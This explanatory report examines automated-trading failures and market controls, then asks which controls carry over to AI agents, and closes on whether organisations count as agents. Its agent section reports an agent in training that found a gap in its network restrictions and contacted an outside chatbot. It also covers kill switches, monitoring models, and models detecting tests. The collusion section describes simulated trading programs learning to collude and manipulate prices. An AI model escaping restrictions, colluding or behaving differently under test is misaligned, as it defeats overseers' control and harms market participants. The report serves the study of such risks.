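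Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 am, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed the large positions as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show account limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, and nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

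Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a software fault, but those servers still had the old code, so the flag now activated Power Peg on them as well.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could fail in similar ways. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

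### Sensible programs and slow people

Most of the programs in the two market crashes made sense on their own. A fund limits its losses by selling as prices fall. A high-frequency trader limits its risk by holding very little, and a market maker avoids trading on false data by pausing when prices jump. But if every market maker pauses at the same moment, nobody is left to buy. A firm that tested its own program in an ordinary market would probably not have found this problem, because it appeared only when many programs responded to one another in a stressed market.

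People were too slow to help in the worst seconds of the flash crash. In the 15 seconds it might take a trader to read the screen and wonder whether the data were correct, the price fell by another 1.7%. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that an operator might understand a fast machine too late to control it.

Speed doesn't explain all three failures, though. In 1987 people had a weekend to see the selling coming, but a fund that held back alone would have kept its shares while the others drove the price down. At Knight, people had 45 minutes and full authority over the router, but they didn't know what was wrong with it. They could have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting it at once and looking for the cause afterwards.

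*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mainly about industrial plants, had explained why people often make poor backups for machines. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to watch for rare faults, although people are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens. When a fault does occur, the operator has to take over in an abnormal situation, using skills they have had little chance to practise, especially if the machine is reliable.

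Some of this fits both events. In 2010, some market makers had to go back to manual trading at the busiest moment of the year, and in 2012, Knight relied on people to watch a screen without alarms. But neither investigation tested whether these people were out of practice. Even a well-trained trader could hardly have handled ten times the usual volume by hand, so the volume may have mattered more than lost skill.

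None of these failures required a program to be intelligent or have a hostile goal. Sarao meant to deceive people, and the traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 meant to profit from the fall, but those were human intentions. The selling program of 2010 didn't check the price as it collapsed, and a slightly more intelligent one that did would have done less harm. But more intelligence wouldn't always help, since the traders of 1987 made the crash worse by understanding what the insurers would have to do next.

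### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for failures of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely forces anything to happen in another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

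Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. Several small faults combine in a way nobody expected, and the effects spread before anyone works out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds a part that can interact with the rest.

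The flash crash fits this description well. It combined a thin market, a large sale, a selling rule based on volume, and thousands of quick resales. Arbitrage spread the fall in prices from futures to shares within minutes. The market makers' automatic pauses, which were safety devices, made the shortage of buyers worse.

Knight's loss fits Perrow's theory less well. The firm's systems were tightly coupled, and the interaction between the old code and the reused flag was hard to foresee. But Perrow distinguished accidents caused by such interactions from ordinary failures of a single part, and a second technician with a checklist could have caught the missing code. Calling the loss inevitable would therefore excuse the firm too easily.

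Critics of Perrow make a similar point about the theory as a whole. Researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have run for long periods with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's supporters can answer that a long safe period doesn't rule out a later accident. This is logically sound, but it makes the theory hard to test, since neither an accident nor its absence would be evidence against it.

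The theory is more useful as advice about design. People can rarely make a market simple, but they can loosen its coupling by adding time between steps. The five-second pause in Chicago did this in 2010, and nobody had to know why prices were falling.

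## Which controls on automated trading worked, and would they work for AI agents?

The controls with the best record are simple limits that block a bad order or a bad price before a trade takes place. Market-wide halts stop trading when they should, but there is little good evidence that they calm traders. Neither kind of control ended the race for speed, and neither is likely to detect programs that have learned to avoid competing with one another. Some of these controls could be applied fairly directly to AI agents, especially hard limits on what a program may do. Others depend on things that markets have and most of an agent's work lacks, such as a price that everyone can watch.

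| Control | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duties | One trading program | Before a firm uses it |
| Pre-trade checks | One order | Before it reaches an exchange |
| Single-share limits | The price of one share | During trading |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | All US shares and share options | When the S&P 500 index has fallen 7%, 13% or 20% |
| Kill switch | One program's or firm's orders | When someone decides to use it |
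| Consolidated audit trail | Records of US orders and trades | Afterwards |

### Halting the whole market

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move beyond a set limit, to give people time to find out what is happening. US exchanges first adopted breakers for the whole market in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) recounts how hard it was to choose the trigger. The first rules stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, then equal to falls of 12% and 19%. By July 1996 shares had risen so much that these triggers equalled falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 the Dow reached both, again at falls of about 4.5% and 7%. The industry thought such falls too small to justify a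 halt.

In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, with the first halt at a 10% fall. The flash crash of 2010 didn't trigger it, because the market fell only 9%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that halt didn't apply after 2:30 pm and the worst of the crash came at about 2:45 pm.

The current market-wide circuit breakers date from 2012 and appear in exchange rulebooks, for example as NYSE Rule 7.12. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US exchanges stop trading shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 pm onward. The SEC made these rules permanent in March 2022, and an exchange's March 2026 filing with the SEC retains them.

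The new breakers first tripped in March 2020, when the market fell 7% on four days. The halts worked mechanically. Exchanges promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halts, and the exchanges cancelled them.

It is harder to say whether the halts calmed traders. A study by the exchanges found that prices were less volatile afterwards and concluded that the breakers had worked. The SEC agreed that they had done no apparent harm but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also normally swing most in the morning and then settle, even without a halt. After each halt the market fell further, to lows between 8% and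 just over 12% below the previous close. These further falls don't show that the breakers failed, because a large fall may have been the correct response to the pandemic.

### The magnet effect

A trading halt can do damage before it starts. An investor who needs cash today and sees the market nearing the limit that triggers a halt has a reason to sell at once, in case the exchange closes. If enough investors do this, their sales push prices to the limit, which is called the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues derived this effect from a mathematical model of investors who trade to share risk. In the model, having a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

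China seemed to provide an example. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both levels, the second only a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

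The spacing between the halt levels probably mattered a great deal. After China's first halt, the index stood at 95% of the previous close, and a further fall of 2.1%, from 95 to 93, would stop everyone from selling until the next day. After a first halt in the US, the index has to fall another 6.5%, from 93 to 87, to trigger a second short pause, and 14%, from 93 to 80, to end trading for the day. American investors therefore have much less reason to rush to sell.

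The Chinese episode isn't a clean test of the magnet effect, because share prices had other reasons to fall. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The market also fell heavily again later that month without a breaker. Still, an SEC advisory subcommittee took the effect seriously enough in 2016 to recommend raising the first US level to 10%.

The exchanges' study of March 2020 found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and the SEC kept those levels. The evidence is thin, because the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March before reversing, and fell by more than 12% on 16 March without reaching 13%, but two such days can't rule out an effect that might appear in one approach out of five. A better test would need many more large falls, but the index has lost 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962.

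### Limits on single shares

In 2010 some shares sold for a cent, which market-wide breakers can't prevent. US exchanges therefore also set limits for each share, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original limits, which were 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes for shares in the main large-company indices, and 10% for the rest. A large company's share that has been trading at $100 can't trade below $95. If the share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, its exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes.

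This control makes certain trades impossible, which a rule can guarantee. It doesn't prevent a slow fall in price, because the band moves down with the average price. It also protects each share separately, which was a weakness on 24 August 2015.

US shares fell steeply at the opening that morning, amid worries about China's economy. The S&P 500 lost about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers normally work out what such a fund is worth by adding up the prices of its shares, and they buy the fund if it is cheaper. With many of the shares paused or not yet open, they couldn't value the funds confidently, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

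In a plan amendment published by the SEC, the exchanges say that the limits have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. Their *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands. Both assessments come from the organisations that run the system, but it is plausible that the limits reduce harm, since no one can now sell a $40 share for a cent during normal hours.

However, trading is spreading beyond normal hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves wider price bands from 9 pm to 4 am, due to start on 6 December 2026. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the closing price and the last price at 7:45 pm, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 pm, it can trade overnight between $72 and $120. Reaching a limit doesn't automatically pause trading,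 but an exchange can call a halt itself.

The bands don't cover the early evening, when many companies announce their results. In 2024, because of a typing error, a results statement by Lyft, the ride-hailing company, gave an expected improvement as 5 percentage points instead of 0.5. Frazier (2024) recounts in *Selling Spirals* that trading programs rushed to buy and the shares rose 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. The programs probably did what their owners wanted, given the number they had read.

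### Checking orders and programs in advance

Pre-trade checks act earlier than any halt. Since 2011, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) has applied to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those who give customers that access. They must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

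Knight Capital was already subject to this rule in August 2012, and it later became the first firm the SEC charged under the rule. Knight's $2 million account limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders. Regulators usually find out whether a required check works only after an accident.

Controls partly worked in a later accident. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. For the rest, they produced 711 lines of warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked past them. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell in portions over the day.

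Swedish shares briefly fell by as much as 8%, and other European markets fell too. The trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, or 0.7% of what the checks had let through. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. The part of the control that could refuse an order worked, but the warnings, which relied on a person reading them, didn't. The loss stayed small mostly because the program sold slowly, which gave the trader time to notice. The selling program of 2010 had a much smaller order but finished it in 20 minutes.

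The European Union also regulates the trading program itself, through Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and the detailed regulation RTS 6. Both have applied since 2018. Before using a program, a firm must test it away from the live market and confirm that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorder. Each year the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

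These tests would have had a fair chance of catching Knight's error, which appeared as soon as the old code received an order. They would be less likely to catch a feedback loop between many firms' programs, like the one in 2010. They could not have caught the Citigroup error, because the program sold what the trader had told it to sell.

The same European rules require a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. A kill switch would have helped Knight a lot, but the firm would still have held the shares it had already bought. Undoing completed actions costs money and is sometimes impossible.

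### The record of who did what

After the flash crash, US investigators took almost five months to piece together what had happened, partly because each exchange kept its own records. In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build a single record, the consolidated audit trail. It covers orders and trades in US shares and options and links them to the firms and customers behind them. It is meant to help regulators find out who caused a crash, and perhaps to deter people who don't want to be identified, but it can't stop a crash.

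The trail is expensive, with an initial 2025 budget of about $249 million according to the SEC, and the industry has fought for years over who should pay. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that an appeals court struck down one funding scheme that year. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) cut costs further in March. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the order deletes data more than three years old and will stop the SEC "from catching crooks" (quoted in FTF News' *SEC implements cost savings plan for CAT system*). In April the SEC opened a review of the trail's scope, funding, security and privacy, according to XBRL International's *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

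The objection has some force, because US authorities took five years to accuse Navinder Sarao over the 2010 crash. With a three-year limit on keeping records, the audit trail's data on the crash would already have been deleted.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has proposed a way to spot trouble in advance. As Frazier describes it, large institutions would send regulators encrypted reports of their positions and plans, which regulators could analyse together without identifying individual institutions. This might have helped in 1987, when the danger was that many funds planned to sell at once. It would help much less with an unplanned error like Knight's.

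### The race for speed

None of these rules removes the reward for being slightly faster than everyone else. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this reward in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) by comparing the E-mini, the share index future at the centre of the 2010 crash, with a fund that tracks the same index. The two should move together, so when one moves first, a fast trader can profit by trading the other before it catches up. These opportunities typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 thousandths by 2011. The profit on each stayed about the same, so faster machines had changed who earned it without reducing it.

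"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" blames the race for speed on continuous trading, in which an exchange handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive. It proposes holding an auction about every tenth of a second, with all orders that arrived in that interval competing on price. Under continuous trading, a firm that is a millionth of a second faster than its rival wins every race. With ten auctions a second, its lead would matter only if news broke in the last millionth of a second before the deadline, which would happen one time in 100,000.

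Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's message records for 43 days in 2015, which, unlike ordinary market data, show the orders that lost each race as well as the one that won. Each large company's shares had about one race a minute. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up around a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth very little, but Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, and that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

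The worldwide figure is rough because it extrapolates from one exchange. It roughly matches the estimate of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who said in Odd Lots' *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down* (2026) that the race is worth single-digit billions a year and that firms now compete in billionths of a second. Mary Jo White, a former head of the SEC, called for less emphasis on speed, but about a decade later GARP (2024), an association of risk managers, found that others still struggled to beat the fastest firms. Exchanges have little reason to change, because they sell the fast connections and data that the race requires.

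Albert Kyle, who worked on the official inquiry into the 1987 crash, proposes another way to slow trading. According to Frazier, traders would state how many shares they want to buy or sell and the maximum speed, and the exchange would fill the order gradually. A large seller would no longer need a program that splits up the order and adjusts its selling as the market moves. This directly addresses the selling that set off the 2010 crash. But it would also slow investors who have a good reason to sell quickly, and they may prefer a market that lets them.

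### Programs that learn to collude

These rules were written mostly for programs that follow instructions. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, the economist Itay Goldstein asks what changes when programs find their own strategies. Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji put learning programs into a simulated market and observed what they learned to do.

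The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with a number for every combination of a market situation *s* and an action *a*, which estimated the profit that the action would eventually bring. After every trade it updated the number:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (profit + discounted value of the best next action)

Here α is the weight given to the latest experience. The program usually took the action with the highest number, but it also tried others, often at first and less often over time.

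The simulated market had a market maker, long-term investors, and "noise traders" who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The learning programs played speculators, who get information about that value. If speculators all trade aggressively on this information, they move the price against one another and earn little. They would earn more if they all held back, as a cartel would. The experimenters didn't tell the programs to cooperate, and the programs had no way to communicate. Yet their profits rose towards the cartel's level when there was little noise trading and when there was a lot, though not in between.

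In the quiet markets, the programs learned something like a threat. If one program traded too aggressively, the price crossed a threshold and the others became aggressive too. Suppose restraint earns a program 10 a round, while trading aggressively earns it 16 in the first round and 6 in each of the next three. Over four rounds, restraint earns 40, compared with 34 for aggressive trading. A program that has tried both will settle on restraint, even though it has no concept of an agreement. With more noise, the price can cross the threshold by chance, which probably makes the threat harder to learn.

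In the noisiest markets, a learning error produced the same result. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average, cautious trading earns 8, and α is 0.1. One unlucky loss of 25 lowers the program's estimate for aggressive trading to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 25 = 6.5, ignoring the value of later actions. The program then chooses cautious trading, and if it has almost stopped experimenting, it may never correct the estimate. Goldstein and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made it harder for others to trade without moving the price and left prices reflecting less of what the speculators knew.

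A second set of experiments used programs that could also plan ahead. These programs learned to manipulate the market, again without communicating. When the asset's value rose, they bought together and pushed the price above that value, which drew in traders who follow trends, and then they sold.

Existing controls would probably miss the collusion. Each order is small and sensibly priced, so it would pass pre-trade checks, and prices don't jump, so circuit breakers wouldn't trigger. The audit trail would record the trades, but regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, as in Sarao's case, and here they would find neither. Goldstein therefore suggests that the law may have to change, presumably to judge programs by their effects. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because a program that trades cautiously to limit its losses can look just like one that colludes.

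So far the results come only from simulations. Goldstein argues that this matters less for programs than for people, since a program isn't aware of being in a laboratory. That is true of a program that is only a table of numbers, but a real market has many more traders, some of them human, and a newcomer can profit by undercutting a cartel. Programs of this kind also need many rounds to settle on a strategy, while real conditions keep changing. Nobody has been able to check whether they collude in real markets, because market data don't show which firms use which algorithms.

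A related worry is that many firms may come to rely on the same model. Gary Gensler, who headed the SEC until January 2025, warned that this could turn a small downturn into a crash. Frazier also reports a reply by the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects the number of models to grow and their strategies to diverge. The collusion experiments can't settle this disagreement because their programs all learned by versions of one method.

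### What carries over to AI agents

Pre-trade checks transfer best to AI agents because they don't require anyone to understand why a program acts. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay on the lessons of Knight Capital, Meelod suggests sorting an agent's possible actions into those it may propose, those it may prepare, those it may carry out with approval, and those it may never take. For example, an agent that compares suppliers should not by default be able to sign contracts or release payments. Meelod worries most about drift, in which different people make sensible changes, such as connecting a database or automating the final click, and after a year the agent has powers that nobody decided to give it.

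The Citigroup case is a warning about the middle category. A person who approves hundreds of actions a day will eventually approve one that should have been stopped, so limits on irreversible actions should block them with no option to override. Such limits are harder to set for some actions than for trades, because "no more than $2 million of shares" is precise, but no number is as obvious for the damage an agent can do by sending emails. Limits on spending, on the number of messages and on access to sensitive data address part of the problem.

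AI companies are already building kill switches. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job on its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number, which it must present whenever it requests output from a model. If a monitor or a person orders a halt, the service marks the number as terminated and refuses further requests. Stopping a job takes at most 35 seconds, a delay that arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. If the service fails, every request is refused. That is a better default than Knight's, whose router kept trading when its safeguards didn't work.

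The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident in September in which an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to end it. They shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. If Control Room had existed, its 35 seconds would have made up less than half a per cent of a delay that long.

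OpenAI had adopted a rule in August that addresses the indecision. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Like market circuit breakers, the rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The September incident shows that people can still hesitate with such a rule in force. Half an hour is also a long time to leave a fast program running, since Knight's entire failure took 45 minutes.

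Market breakers avoid this hesitation because they are triggered by a single number, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and no one has to decide whether the fall is suspicious. There is no such number for an AI agent's work. OpenAI uses other models to examine what an agent does and, where available, its reasoning, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Those models have to make a judgement, and they can miss a real problem or flag harmless behaviour. Meelod also objects that much of the harm from AI may be slow and spread out, as with a biased hiring tool, so that there is never a particular moment when an alarm should go off.

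A halt also needs a place where it can take effect. Share orders have to pass through an exchange. OpenAI put its switch in the few pieces of software that produce its models' output, rather than in each researcher's code, because all of its research jobs have to pass through that software. The same approach can work for any model that a company runs on its own machines, but not for a model whose weights are public, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without going through the company's software.

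Identification raises the same problem. An exchange knows which broker sent an order, and investigators can usually use the audit trail to find the customer. An agent often acts through its user's accounts, so a website's operator may not know that the visitor is a program, let alone whose program it is. OpenAI proposed in September that developers keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such records would help an investigation inside one company, but the audit trail is valuable because it combines the records of all firms. Combining them took years and an order from the SEC, even in a regulated industry.

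Exchanges and trading firms can also correct some mistakes after they happen. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash, and a firm that has bought the wrong shares can sell them at a loss. But if an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends out confidential records, no one can undo it. Preventive controls therefore matter more for agents than for trading, and a fast kill switch matters somewhat less.

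Testing beforehand is harder with AI agents, however. European rules rely on a trading program behaving in a test as it will in the market, which is reasonable for a program that can't distinguish the two. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often this happens. A trading program also stays the same until someone changes it, whereas an agent may behave differently after an update to its model or to any tool it uses, so its approval may be out of date within months.

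Stopping an agent can do harm too, as the market makers' automatic pauses did in 2010. A research job is easy to stop because few people depend on it. If hospitals or payment systems come to rely on agents, their operators will need to decide who takes over the work during a halt and check whether those people can still do it.

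## Are large organisations superhuman, and in what respects?

A large organisation can do more work than any individual, and often better work if the work can be divided. Its strategy is seldom much better than its best members could devise alone, and it usually reacts more slowly than one person would. People have nevertheless compared organisations to artificial beings for centuries, mostly because a group can pursue aims that its members don't share, which is a separate question from how capable it is.

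### From Leviathan to "slow AI"

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing living bodies with clockwork. He reasoned that if a watch that moves itself by springs and wheels has a kind of artificial life, people can also build an "artificial man", and that the state is one. The sovereign is its soul, officials are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each limb do its duty. Hobbes held that the state was bigger and stronger than a natural man, but didn't claim that it was cleverer.

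Wiener (1950) took up the idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings* after Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed his earlier book on cybernetics. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would collect data on markets and public opinion and make the state the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens. He wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was "nothing but a pleasant joke" by comparison. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He worried more that leaders would use it to control other people, or would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of sorts, made up of "a machine-like group of men". Wiener argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, they are parts of a machine even though they are flesh and blood.

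The current version of the idea that companies resemble AIs comes largely from two science fiction writers. One of them, Stross (2017), called companies "very old, very slow AIs". A company is artificial, but the law treats it as a person. It has goals, and it replaces employees much as a body replaces cells. Even a chief executive must leave if their behaviour damages the company. Whatever it sells, a company must bring in money or it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger rival, so all companies pursue revenue. Stross compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He conceded that real companies have several aims at once, including the wishes of whoever is running them.

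In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) started from a similar example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea, but then realised that companies already behave this way. The people in charge can presumably ask that question, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross and Chiang both think technology billionaires project fears about their own companies onto computers.

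Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that companies and future AIs might well resemble each other, since both are optimisers that aren't human, but argued that this is no reason to think the AIs harmless. Alexander also attributed companies' apparent lack of insight to their incentives. Facebook in a sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because it consists of people who know it, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

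Companies do not always act on the pressures described above. Arbital points out that executives pass up profitable options for fear of personal legal trouble, and that some companies respond lazily to competition. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but their staff would probably still resist a plan that would kill the staff themselves. The objective that best predicts a company's behaviour is therefore often a mixture of profit and its managers' private interests.

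### When does a group count as an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more careful test in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group is an agent if it has states that work like beliefs and aims, and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. A company that adopts a plan through its board and carries it out can qualify, but a crowd running for an exit doesn't. The test doesn't require consciousness. In a 2021 paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List classes both companies and some AI systems as non-human agents with goals.

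List and Pettit discuss a voting problem that shows why talk of a company's beliefs is not always shorthand for the beliefs of its members. Suppose three directors agree that they should build a factory only if demand is high and the cost is acceptable.

| | Is demand high? | Is the cost acceptable? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
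| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. A board that wants a coherent policy has to give up one of them. If it votes only on the two conditions and lets the decision follow, for example, the company will build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. Anyone who wants to predict the company's next step therefore needs to know its decision procedure as well as its directors' opinions.

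*What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* cites the economist Mancur Olson's point that what a group does need not reflect the interests or intentions of its members. It adds that most chief executives have little room for manoeuvre and that rival groups share power inside a large corporation. This rivalry is a reason to doubt that a corporation is an agent, though, because a company whose divisions work against each other may fail the test of consistency. Passing the test also doesn't make a group superhuman, since the three directors could be a group agent and still be worse at business than a competent shopkeeper.

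### Work that divides

The best evidence that organisations can be superhuman is still the design of an airliner. Stross used this example in a 2019 talk, *Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?* He pointed out that the process for designing, testing and building a Boeing 787 doesn't depend on any particular person, and concluded that Boeing probably doesn't have a mind.

AISafety.info also gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. A coffee chain sells more coffee than a single café owner could, though each cup may be no better. A phone company exceeds an individual in quality as well as volume, since one person couldn't learn enough about radios, batteries and screens to make a comparable phone. In both cases, the pieces of the job also have to fit together, as they do in building an aircraft. An engineer can work on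 the landing gear without understanding the engines, provided that both teams stick to an agreed weight.

The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that many organisations already have more than human intelligence and are working to increase it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led an institute that studied AI risk, had objected that no organisation is better than people at nearly everything people do, from composing music to proving theorems, and that human brains have to fit inside skulls. The post replies that only skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that an organisation includes its computers, which can fill a warehouse.

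The first reply sets a very low standard, because even a pocket calculator has all the skills relevant to its goals. The second is more interesting. We can reasonably count a company's computers as part of the company, but then some of its superhuman abilities are simply those of the machines. A bank's fast trading program, for example, isn't evidence about what people can achieve by organising.

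A commenter on the post objected that organisations have severely diminishing returns as they grow. Another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be right, because an organisation may gain less from each new member and still become very powerful by having a great many members.

### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Arbital argues against calling companies superintelligent, partly on the grounds that outsiders can identify some of their errors in advance. Its two standards of efficiency, discussed earlier, require that outsiders can't do this. Arbital observes that a company's share price often jumps when the company abandons a policy that investors had long considered a mistake, such as keeping its chief executive.

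Such mistakes can last even though investors are quick to correct a wrong price, because a company can be run inefficiently and still have an efficient share price. Suppose everyone agrees that a company is worth $100 a share under a new chief executive but only $90 under the present one, who seems secure. The price will be about $90, which is correct. An investor who sees the mistake can't make money from it, because buying shares doesn't remove the chief executive. Only the board, or someone who buys enough shares to control the board, can do that.

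A jump in the share price doesn't prove there was a mistake, since investors may be wrong about the new chief executive too, and people tend to remember the dismissals that worked. But the argument needs only some cases in which outsiders could reliably have advised a company to do better by its own standards, and there are very likely many.

Arbital also notes that few companies use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. It suggests this may be because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. If so, companies fail to collect useful knowledge from their staff because managers don't want to hear it.

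Arbital argues that corporate strategy resembles Go more than it resembles aircraft design, and that companies are usually less shrewd than their cleverest employee. In its example, a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have let the strongest player on its staff choose the moves. It would probably not have played much above that player's level, so it would have lost to the world champion. The argument seems plausible, but Arbital offers no measurements, and nobody has a rating system for corporate strategy.

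### Kasparov against the World

Arbital's other example is a real game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov played White against a "World" team that anyone could join on a Microsoft website. Each side had a day for each move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World team had advisers as well as voters. The organisers appointed four young players to recommend moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the team's unofficial leader. Participants, including some grandmasters, posted analysis on a public message board and checked ideas with chess engines. Krush and her helpers collected the best analysis in a branching record of possible continuations and explained their choices to the voters, who followed her recommendations for most of the game. Late in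 the game, one of her recommendations did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a different move.

Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in history, said he had never put so much effort into a game. Krush was far weaker, and most of the voters were weaker still. If 50,000 amateurs had voted without advice or discussion, they would almost certainly have lost quickly. The team's organisation seems to have raised its play well above what Krush could have managed alone.

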